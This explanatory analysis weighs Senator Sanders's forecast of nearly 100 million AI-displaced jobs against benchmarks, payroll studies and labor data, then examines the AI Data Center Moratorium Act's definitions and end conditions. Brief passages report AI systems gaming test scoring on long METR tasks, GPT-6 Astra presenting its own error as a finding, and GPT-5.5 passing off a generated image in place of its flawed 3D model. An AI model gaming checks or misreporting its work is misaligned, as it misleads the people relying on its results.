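The Carnegie Endowment attributes the wide spread of forecasts to uncertainty about how fast AI will improve, how quickly businesses will adopt it, how well it can substitute for people and what it will cost. Forecasters are also often predicting different things.

The Carnegie Endowment notes that some researchers predict advanced AI systems could become "drop-in remote workers," able to take over the whole job of someone who works at a computer. If they are right, the condition behind Sanders's truck driver example could hold for much office work, though employers would still have to decide how many people to replace.

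Company finance chiefs, who make some of those decisions, expect much smaller losses in the short run. In a survey that Fortune (2026) reported in March, they expected to lose 0.4 percent of roles in 2026, or about 502,000 out of 125 million. This is closest to a forecast of displacement, but it covers only one year, and finance chiefs may not foresee what the next generation of models can do.

Anthropic's economists have tried to connect capability to employment. In September 2026, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presented a model in which people's jobs are bundles of tasks that AI can speed up, take over, leave alone or add to. The researchers described three scenarios for the United States in 2030:

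| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI | Workers' share of income | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 59.4% | Within historical range |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 56.1% | Within historical range |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 45.2% | Above typical recession levels |

The model's extreme scenario assumes, as Sanders fears, that AI will do most knowledge work almost entirely by itself and create almost no new knowledge tasks for people. Knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10 percent, while pay rises in other occupations because a richer economy needs more construction workers and nurses. Unemployment in this scenario is 11.9 percent, according to the model's technical report.

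The researchers gave no probabilities for the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 Americans how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. With the typical answers as inputs, the model produced an unemployment rate of around 5 percent. About a tenth of respondents had views that matched the extreme scenario. These results depend on the model as well as the answers, because respondents did not predict unemployment themselves.

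Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model leaves out recessions, government policy and highly capable robots.

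When Sanders spoke, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had most recently projected a net gain of 5.2 million jobs between 2024 and 2034. In August 2026 it projected a gain of 5.9 million between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) noted that this 3.5 percent growth is far below the previous decade's 10.9 percent, and that other reports had linked slower job growth to a large drop in immigration. The bureau expects demand for AI to help create 926,700 jobs in professional, scientific and technical services.

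These projections are weaker evidence against Sanders's warning than they seem, because the bureau's economists assume that the economy will be near full employment in the final year. Their projected job total therefore depends mainly on how many people will want to work, and their method could not produce a forecast of mass unemployment. Their figures for particular occupations are more informative, because they adjust those for the expected effects of AI.

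### Putting the 97 million on the same scale

The numbers can be compared as yearly averages, but some measure displacement and others measure net change. For Anthropic's extreme scenario, the comparison below uses a loss of about 23 million jobs. That figure is based on 170.3 million total jobs, the company's estimate that 62.2 percent of workers do knowledge work, and the technical report's 21.5 percent fall in knowledge employment.

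| Forecast | What it measures | Period | Change in jobs | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | Displacement | Ten years | −97 million | −9.7 million |
| Finance chiefs | Displacement | 2026 | −0.5 million | −0.5 million |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | Net change in knowledge jobs | Mid-2026 to 2030 | About −23 million | −5 to −6 million |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Net change in all jobs | 2025 to 2035 | +5.9 million | +0.6 million |

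The staff's yearly average is about 19 times what the finance chiefs expected for 2026. Losses could start slowly and still reach the staff's total of 97 million in ten years if they accelerated. But starting from 502,000 a year, they would have to grow by about 61 percent every year, and about 37 million would come in the last year. The staff's average is also well above the one in Anthropic's extreme scenario, though the staff included robots and Anthropic did not.

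The staff and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could both be right. If machines displaced 97 million workers and employment still reached 176.2 million in 2035, the economy would have to create about 103 million jobs in a decade. If it replaced only half of the lost jobs, employment would fall to about 122 million, a catastrophe even though the net loss would be half the staff's figure. Sanders's argument needs a forecast of net job loss, which depends at least as much on how much new work people can get as on how many tasks machines can do.

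Anthropic's economists think it could become clear within the next year or two which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). To identify a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," a possibility that Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr has also raised, the company's researchers would look for unemployment to double from 3 to 6 percent in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. A change that large would show up clearly in their data (Fortune, 2026).

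## What AI tests and employment records show

Besides his staff's estimate, Sanders gave the Senate two measurements, according to the Congressional Record. He said that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and he cited a Stanford study that had found a 16 percent "relative decline" in employment for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

### How long a task AI can complete

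The seven-month figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50 percent time horizon" as the length of task that it would complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the AI is usually several times faster.

METR measures the horizon in four steps:

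1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the AI system six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. It finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

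chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the system completes 94 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 50 percent of 16-hour tasks. The 50 percent rate partly reflects how well the system is suited to different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

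Sanders's seven-month doubling time is close to the long-run average but too slow for recent years. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, or six and a half months. For models released since 2023, it cut its estimate from 165 days to 131. By October 2026 the doubling time was about 129 days, with a likely range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 129 days grows about sevenfold.

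The latest values are hard to pin down because the best models are near the limit of what the test can measure. As of October, Metavert reported, METR listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and judged the top models likely to be at 16 hours or more. METR warns that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours with its present tasks. The top horizon drops to three or four hours if the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had scored as successes, because the AI had gamed the scoring.

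METR cautions against reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of someone's job. It times people who are new to the task, as a newly hired freelancer would be, and an experienced employee who knows the project would be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks.

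### Tests on paid work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Reviewers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both scored an average of 65 percent. They warned that this does not mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work, since the models may have earned their points on the easier parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. If an employee made this mistake,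 a colleague would have to spend time finding and fixing it.

The models passed one task, making a basic chart. Epoch dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported on a second round in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

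Epoch's test covers one small, unusual employer, while the Remote Labor Index covers 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder reported that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and count a project as automated if a client would find the AI's version at least as good.

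| When | Best model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2025 | Best agent then available | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) relays the November result from Anthropic, in which GPT-6 Astra automated 20.8 percent. Better models, better tools and larger budgets all contributed to the rise. For the July test, the center gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional programs and added a second AI that criticized the work before delivery.

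A rough example shows when such results begin to matter to a client. The center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Suppose a client has 100 projects that freelancers would do for $600 each, tries the AI on all of them at $150 each, and pays a freelancer whenever the AI fails. Trying the AI costs $15,000. The client saves $9,480 in freelancer fees if the AI succeeds on 15.8 percent of projects, and $24,780 if it succeeds on 41.3 percent. The break-even rate is 25 percent, so by this arithmetic the best models crossed it between July and November. The example assumes that Fable 5.2 costs no more to run than Fable 5 did and that checking the work is free.

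Checking AI's work takes effort, and AI is not yet good at it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a picture of its malformed 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

Freelance marketplaces are a natural place to look for signs that clients are replacing freelancers with AI on a large scale. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding. Growth in AI-related projects also doesn't show whether freelancers overall have more or less work.

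### Passing a task and replacing a worker

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that an employer could replace the worker. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expected progress on the tests to correlate with real usefulness, but found the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. A freelance brief comes with its input files attached, whereas much of the work in many jobs is finding out what the client needs, getting the files from someone who is on vacation, and taking responsibility for the result.

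AI has already scored high on a test without a large effect on employment. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, but Epoch AI pointed out that AI's economic effects remained muted.

The tests also miss most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the Labor Department's list of occupations and found that only 208 of 923 had even one task with at least five test questions. Coverage was good for computing, at 29 of 36 occupations, and poor for healthcare practitioners, at 12 of 89. So the tests provide little evidence for or against the committee staff's prediction that machines would take 40 percent of registered nurses' jobs.

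They are even weaker evidence about fast food, the largest single loss in the staff's table. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a simulation in which a model controls a pair of robot arms, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent in Anthropic's tests. This is some evidence that general AI models are getting better at physical work. But Hinchcliffe, who expects large job losses from AI, cautions that doing well in a simulation is different from having a fleet of working robots.

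AI can eliminate jobs before it can do every part of them. If software saves six analysts a sixth of their time, five of them can do the same work, and the employer can let one go. Whether this happens depends on demand, as the earlier example of the tax preparers showed. Employment records matter because test scores can't show whether employers are cutting jobs this way.

### The Stanford study of young workers

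Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025. They used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. Their main sample covered several million workers a month, enough to follow small groups that are hard to track in government surveys, such as software developers in their early twenties.

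They sorted occupations into five levels of AI exposure, using scores from the OpenAI-led study that the committee's staff also built on. Then they compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations with those in the least exposed, and also looked at older workers in the same occupations. If AI were replacing inexperienced workers in particular, employment would fall for young workers in exposed jobs but not for the other groups.

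They found that between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6 percent, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent. Employment of young software developers fell by nearly a fifth from its peak in late 2022. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. Pay changed much less than employment did.

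For their headline number, the researchers used a stricter comparison that removed anything that affected all workers at a company in a given month. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 13 percent in relative terms in the August version and 16 percent in the November 2025 revision, which Sanders cited.

Sanders quoted the figure accurately, but "relative" is easy to miss. It means that employment in the exposed group ended up 16 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the comparison group. The actual change depends on how the comparison group did:

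| Employment of young workers in the least exposed jobs | Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Rises 20% | Rises 0.8% |
| Rises 10% | Falls 7.6% |
| Stays the same | Falls 16% |
| Falls 10% | Falls 24.4% |

Every row is a 16 percent relative decline. The figure excludes everyone over 25, so it does not mean that 16 percent of all exposed jobs have gone. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 1.5 percent of all workers, even an actual 16 percent fall in their employment would amount to about 390,000 jobs. That is a serious problem for people starting a career, but it is less than half a percent of 97 million.

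### Other explanations for the decline

The payroll records show when employment fell and for whom, but not why. Critics have offered three other explanations that all fit the timing at least as well as AI does.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates hurt industries that depend on cheap borrowing, such as technology, and companies that want to save money often stop hiring before they lay anyone off. A hiring freeze hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job.

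Technology companies had also hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic, so some decline from the 2022 peak would have been likely even without AI. Measuring from that peak makes the fall look larger.

The third explanation is a tax rule. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for domestic software development over five years instead of taking it at once, which raised the short-run cost of employing developers. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025.

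Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have answers to much of this. They compare workers at the same company in the same month, so a rise in interest rates that makes a company cut back on everyone would not produce the result. The pattern remained when they left out technology companies and computing occupations, so pandemic hiring in tech or a tax rule about software can't easily explain it. It also remained when they left out jobs that people can do remotely. Exposure to AI did not predict young workers' employment before language models spread, even when unemployment jumped in 2020.

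These points count strongly against the tax explanation and fairly strongly against the overhiring one. Interest rates are harder to rule out. A company facing higher borrowing costs might keep its cashiers, whom it needs now, but postpone hiring junior analysts, who take a year or two to become useful. Because junior analysts' work is more exposed to AI than most cashiers' work, the same-company comparison would make the postponement look like an effect of AI.

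In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms to identify companies that had advertised for people to bring generative AI into the business. Junior employment at those companies fell relative to other companies from early 2023, mainly because they hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. This supports the Stanford result with separate data. However, companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, such as having hired more during the pandemic.

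### Studies that found little or no effect

Researchers who look at larger groups have mostly found no effect from AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on either in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. But their records ended in 2024, when the models were much weaker, and Denmark's labor market differs from America's.

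In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale examined whether Americans had been changing occupations unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. They found no "discernible disruption" after 33 months. The mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than it did when the internet spread, and some of that change had begun before ChatGPT.

These results conflict with the Stanford study less than they seem to. If the young workers in the most exposed jobs are 1.5 percent of the workforce, a sharp drop in their employment would barely change the national total. AI could have made it harder to get a first job in programming without yet changing employment as a whole.

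Newer evidence comes mainly from surveys of employers. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarized a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, revised in 2026, based on a survey of executives in several countries. Although 78 percent of their firms used AI, the executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. More than 40 percent of the firms expected AI to raise or lower their employment. The executives thought AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth and would add 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

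Employers have also been poor at predicting their own cuts. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents to a 2025 McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, only 14 percent said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. One reason may be that many people still rarely use AI. In an August 2026 PwC survey, 53 percent of US employees used it at least a few times a year and 32 percent used it often.

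The most carefully designed studies stop in 2024 or 2025, and the 2026 evidence is mostly opinion. None of it covers a full year of work with models like Fable 5.2, which automated 41.3 percent of the freelance projects. The evidence is therefore more useful for judging the effects of weaker AI than for predicting those of current models.

### Employment in late 2026

The official figures are more recent, but they count all jobs and don't separate AI from other causes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment fell from 4.5 percent to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The bureau also lowered its job figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

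Unemployment can fall even when employers add few jobs, because people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The share of adults who were working or looking for work fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent over the year, while the number of people with jobs hardly changed, at about 163.6 million. Falling unemployment would be misleading if workers who had lost their jobs to AI were giving up the search, but the bureau counted only 328,000 people who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, 120,000 fewer than in October.

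Lower immigration is a more likely reason for weak job growth, because a slow-growing population needs fewer new jobs. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, called the loss of 6,000 jobs ordinary monthly noise and expected unemployment to keep falling despite weak job growth. He doubted that the labor force was really shrinking yet.

If AI is replacing people, office workers should be among the first to lose their jobs, because AI gets its best test results on office work. Yet unemployment among college graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent during the year. Anthropic's economists are watching for unemployment to double in the occupations most exposed to AI, though workers in those occupations are not the same group as college graduates. The graduate figure also leaves out most of the young workers in the Stanford study, so the figure and the study's findings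 can both be correct.

Similarly, the share of jobs that were open fell to 4 percent in December 2025 and recovered to 4.6 percent by October 2026. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services, two fields he considered vulnerable to AI, led the October increase. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 129,000 fewer jobs in financial activities in November 2026 than at their peak in May 2025. Employers can also leave openings unfilled.

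### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025 to AI. In January 2026, they attributed about 7,600 to AI, or 7 percent of that month's total.

Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. A chief executive sounds more competent saying that AI has made 500 people unnecessary than admitting to having hired 500 too many. Sam Altman has complained about this "AI-washing". Other companies cut staff to pay for AI, so people lose their jobs even though AI isn't doing their work.

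The count can also be too low. A company that expects bad publicity may cite "restructuring" instead of AI. More importantly, an employer that stops hiring graduates has nothing to announce, and the Harvard study suggests that this is the main way companies have cut junior jobs. The count also includes planned cuts, which employers do not always carry out. The totals therefore show what companies want to say about AI, but they are weak evidence of how many jobs it has taken.

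### Truck drivers and accountants

If the job losses Sanders quoted for truck drivers and accountants were spread evenly over ten years, about 103,000 driving jobs and 99,000 accounting jobs would disappear every year.

Neither occupation had begun to shrink when the staff made their estimate. Their figures imply that about 2.2 million people drove heavy trucks in 2023 and about 1.55 million worked as accountants or auditors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted slightly more of each in 2024, about 2.24 million drivers and 1.58 million accountants and auditors. It expected both occupations to grow by 4 or 5 percent over the following decade. The 2024 counts are weak evidence about the effects of 2026 AI models, but they show that employment growth in both occupations would have to reverse for the forecast to come true.

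Newer figures cover industries, which only partly match the occupations. In November 2026, transportation and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a small change. Couriers and messengers alone lost 22,000, so the rest of the industry gained about 9,000. Employment in professional and business services, which includes accounting firms, also changed little. Neither change suggests a collapse, but many truck drivers and accountants work in other industries.

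Truck drivers could lose their jobs quickly once driverless trucks work in most weather and on most roads, and once companies have bought enough of them.

AI can already do much of an accountant's work but can overlook what the client didn't ask about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 realistic tax cases with 1,789 files. In one case, a woman who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that she could exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if she sold on either date. It didn't warn her that she would lose this right if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027, an omission that a client might not discover until the tax bill arrives.

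The woman could still have saved an accountant's fee, and an accountant who checks the agent's answer could serve more clients. Either way, the profession might need fewer people, so the example is evidence against full automation of tax advice for now but not against job losses.

### The pace that 97 million implies

The staff's yearly average of 9.7 million lost jobs is about 808,000 a month. US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to official data reported in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Carter's *Job Market* (2026) put the October figure at 1.567 million. At that rate, ordinary layoffs total about 19 million a year.

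| | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement implied by the staff's estimate | 808,000 | 9.7 million |
| Layoffs and discharges, at the October 2026 rate | 1,567,000 | 18.8 million |
| People who quit, at the September 2026 rate | 3,400,000 | 40.8 million |

The staff's figure is therefore about half the number of ordinary layoffs in a year, which makes it sound less extreme than "100 million jobs" does. But this comparison has the same weakness as Rinehart's with job turnover, because ordinary layoffs include jobs that employers fill again.

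If employers laid off 808,000 people a month on top of the usual number, monthly layoffs would rise by half, to about 2.4 million. An increase that large would be obvious, but layoffs stayed flat in September and fell slightly in October.

Employers could also cut 808,000 jobs a month without laying anyone off, by not replacing about one in four of the people who quit. Layoff figures would then look normal, but openings and hiring should fall, and young people looking for a first job would notice first. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, about as many as in August, and had 7.739 million openings in October, the most since May 2024.

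The staff published their report in October 2025. If the job losses they projected over ten years came at an even pace, machines would have displaced about 10.5 million people by November 2026. Payrolls grew by roughly 800,000 over the year to October, so the economy would have had to create more than 10 million replacement jobs without any visible rise in layoffs. Displacement so far has much more likely been far below that pace. The ten-year total could still prove right, but only if losses accelerate sharply.

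## What the data center bill would do

Sanders's bill, S. 4214, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would halt data center construction, require a set of public reports and ban exports of computer hardware. Its opening findings quote Musk, Amodei, Gates and other executives, and cite Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. The bill doesn't mention the forecast of nearly 100 million lost jobs, the biggest number in Sanders's speech. Findings explain why Congress is acting and have little legal force of their own, so the bill would have the same legal effect whether or not the forecast is right.

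Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The introduced text matches the previous evening's draft except for the spacing of one phrase in the findings. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House companion, H.R. 9442, on June 24. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, presumably because of the export ban, to Foreign Affairs. The House bill's definition, halt and export ban match the Senate wording, and the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* calls the two bills identical.

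On November 17, House supporters were still urging Congress to pass the measure, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Which sites count

The bill has its own definition of an AI data center. It covers the buildings, equipment and fixed items such as server racks on one site, or on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites, if the same company owns, operates or controls them. A company therefore couldn't escape the halt by splitting a 30-megawatt (MW) project into two 15 MW buildings next door to each other. A site counts if it meets either of these tests:

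1. Someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale."
2. It can draw more than 20 MW, and it has equipment suited to power-hungry chips. It must be able to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of computers), or have a cooling system that brings liquid to individual components or submerges them in it.

A site that draws 100 MW all day uses about as much electricity as 80,000 average US households, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), so a 20 MW site would use as much as about 16,000. An advanced AI chip can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as an ordinary data center processor, according to the same report. Twenty of these chips could therefore use all of a 20-kilowatt rack's power, leaving none for its other equipment.

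Three invented sites show how the tests work:

| Site | Maximum power | Most power to one rack | Liquid cooling | AI at scale | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs a chatbot for two million people | 6 MW | 15 kW | No | Probably | Probably |
| A film studio renders animation without AI | 25 MW | 40 kW | Yes | No | Yes |
| A storage company keeps backup files | 30 MW | 10 kW | No | No | No |

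The chatbot site counts even though it is far below 20 MW, because the first test has no minimum size. The film studio's site counts even though it runs no AI, because the second test covers only power and equipment. The storage site is the largest but falls outside the definition. If its owner rewired one rack to take 20 kilowatts, the whole site would meet the second test.

A court would probably find that the halt forbids the rewiring itself. Lawyers could argue otherwise because the site would not be an AI data center until the work was finished, but the same is true of an empty field, and the halt plainly covers building an AI data center there.

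### "At scale" and other undefined terms

The bill doesn't define "at scale," which could refer to the number of users, the amount of compute or the size of the model. A chatbot with two million users would probably qualify under any of these definitions, but it's unclear whether a hospital would qualify if it runs one small model on every X-ray it takes.

The bill also doesn't define artificial intelligence. Banks use AI models to spot fraud and streaming services use them to recommend films, both for millions of customers. Read literally, the first test could also cover the data centers behind these services. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticizes the bill's definition of covered data centers as overbroad, noting that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. That share doesn't measure how many sites the bill would cover, because one building can handle both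 AI and other work, but the film studio example lends the objection some force.

Changing the power threshold wouldn't solve the problem of separating AI data centers from ordinary ones, which the Congressional Research Service suggests lawmakers may find hard. It notes that other bills in this Congress set the threshold at 50 or 100 MW. A higher threshold would exempt more ordinary sites but also let larger AI sites avoid the second test. The moratorium bill keeps the threshold low and adds conditions about racks and cooling, which should exclude many older sites, though fewer as ordinary data centers install denser equipment.

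Even lawyers have summarized the definition too narrowly. Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) describes the bill as a halt for data centers that need 20 MW or more. A developer who relied on that description might wrongly think the bill would not cover a 6 MW site for a chatbot.

### What would have to stop

In his speech, Sanders proposed a ban on new AI data centers, and the bill's official title also refers to "new data centers." But the halt covers the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers, and such work "may not commence or proceed." A company could not start a new site, finish a half-built one or upgrade one already running. Courts generally follow a law's operative words over its title when those words are clear.

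The sponsors describe this part of the bill in different ways. Their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), applies the halt to "all new AI data center projects." *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, includes "the expansion of existing data centers." That is closer to the bill's text but may still be too narrow, because an owner can upgrade a data center without expanding it.

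The bill would stop projects already in progress from the day of enactment, a possibility Troutman advised builders to consider with any moratorium. It has no exception for nearly finished buildings, hospitals or national defense. Contractors would have to decide who pays for idle workers, stored equipment and longer insurance coverage.

Existing data centers could continue operating. Companies could keep training models in them, selling access to those models and improving their software, so the bill would not halt AI development.

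### Would new chips count as an upgrade?

The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, so it's unclear whether owners could install newer chips during the halt. If a 100 MW data center replaced all its chips with ones that do twice as many calculations for the same electricity, its compute would double without a larger building or power supply. If "upgrading" means only enlarging the building or its power supply, the owner may replace the chips every few years, and the site's compute will keep growing. If it includes installing better equipment, the owner must keep the old chips until the halt ends.

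The broader reading seems closer to the text. The definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so improving the equipment could well count as upgrading the data center. The broader reading also fits the sponsors' aim of slowing AI, which would be hard to do if companies could fill their existing buildings with better chips. But it complicates maintenance. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one is a repair, but replacing it with a newer model might be illegal, even if nobody sells the old one anymore.

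Under the broader reading, the bill could also work against its environmental purpose. Installing a cooling system that uses less water would count as upgrading the data center, and the bill has no exception for such improvements. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence. The bill does not direct any agency to write rules that settle the question, so owners might have to wait for a court to decide.

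### What would end the halt

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that "ensure" a list of protections, and until one of those laws expressly ended the halt. The list follows the three purposes in Sanders's speech, but it is much more specific:

| Protection | Possible evidence | What the bill leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release | A law that requires an agency's approval | What counts as a product, and how safe is safe enough |
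| Policies to prevent job displacement | Employment records | How much displacement is acceptable |
| AI companies' wealth shared with the public | A tax, public fund or dividend | How much they must share |
| No increase in consumers' utility bills | Bills compared with an estimate of bills without the data center | Who makes the estimate |
| No worsening of climate change or harm to the environment | Emissions and water records | Whether any harm at all is allowed |
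| Consent of affected communities | A local vote or veto | Who is affected |
| No government subsidies | Tax and spending records | Whether tax breaks count |
| Union jobs with strong labor standards | Contracts and wage records | How many jobs must be union jobs |

The last five would apply only to data centers that companies build or upgrade after the halt ends.

Some of these are fairly easy to check, such as whether a law requires federal approval or whether a builder has signed a project labor agreement, a contract with unions that sets the terms for a construction project. It is much harder to know whether a law *ensures* a result, since that may take years to show.

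If a household's monthly electricity bill rises from $150 to $165 after a data center opens, the data center may have caused only part of the increase. Storms and old power lines might have raised the bill to $160 anyway, in which case the data center added $5. Nobody can observe what the bill would have been without the data center, so a regulator has to estimate it, and the company and its opponents will probably prefer different estimates.

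Local consent raises a similar problem. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that a data center in one town can raise bills for everyone in the utility's service region. If all those customers count as "affected," a vote in the host town is not enough to establish consent.

The condition about jobs is the vaguest, although jobs dominated Sanders's case in February. Read strictly, a requirement to prevent displacement would bar a company from replacing 20 bookkeepers with software even if 20 better jobs opened elsewhere. Few economists would recommend such a rule, and it would be very hard to enforce against employers who stopped hiring. A looser reading would require only policies that aim to reduce displacement, and almost any program could meet that standard.

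Some measures in the October 2025 staff report fit this condition better than others. A tax on companies that replace workers with machines would discourage displacement. A 32-hour workweek might prevent some of it by spreading the remaining work among more people. Wage insurance or a universal basic income would help people after they lost their jobs, so these policies fit better under sharing the wealth. The bill doesn't require any of these policies by name.

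In practice Congress would decide when it had done enough. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium with a single sentence and pass none of the protections. The list is best read as what the sponsors want in return for lifting the halt. Even if Congress passed every protection on the list, the halt would continue unless a law expressly ended it. Anyone able to block a bill in either chamber, or a president willing to veto one, could therefore help keep the halt in place.

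### Reports and enforcement

The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a public report every three months on all AI data centers in the country, existing and new. It would cover each site's energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, noise, wastewater, cooling chemicals, wages, and financing. The reports would have to continue after the moratorium ended.

Each report must also give the number of temporary and permanent jobs created at each data center, but it does not have to estimate how many jobs are lost elsewhere because of the AI that runs there. The reports would therefore help a town decide whether a developer had exaggerated the local benefits, but they would do little to test Sanders's forecast. To test it, the government would have to collect information from the employers who use AI.

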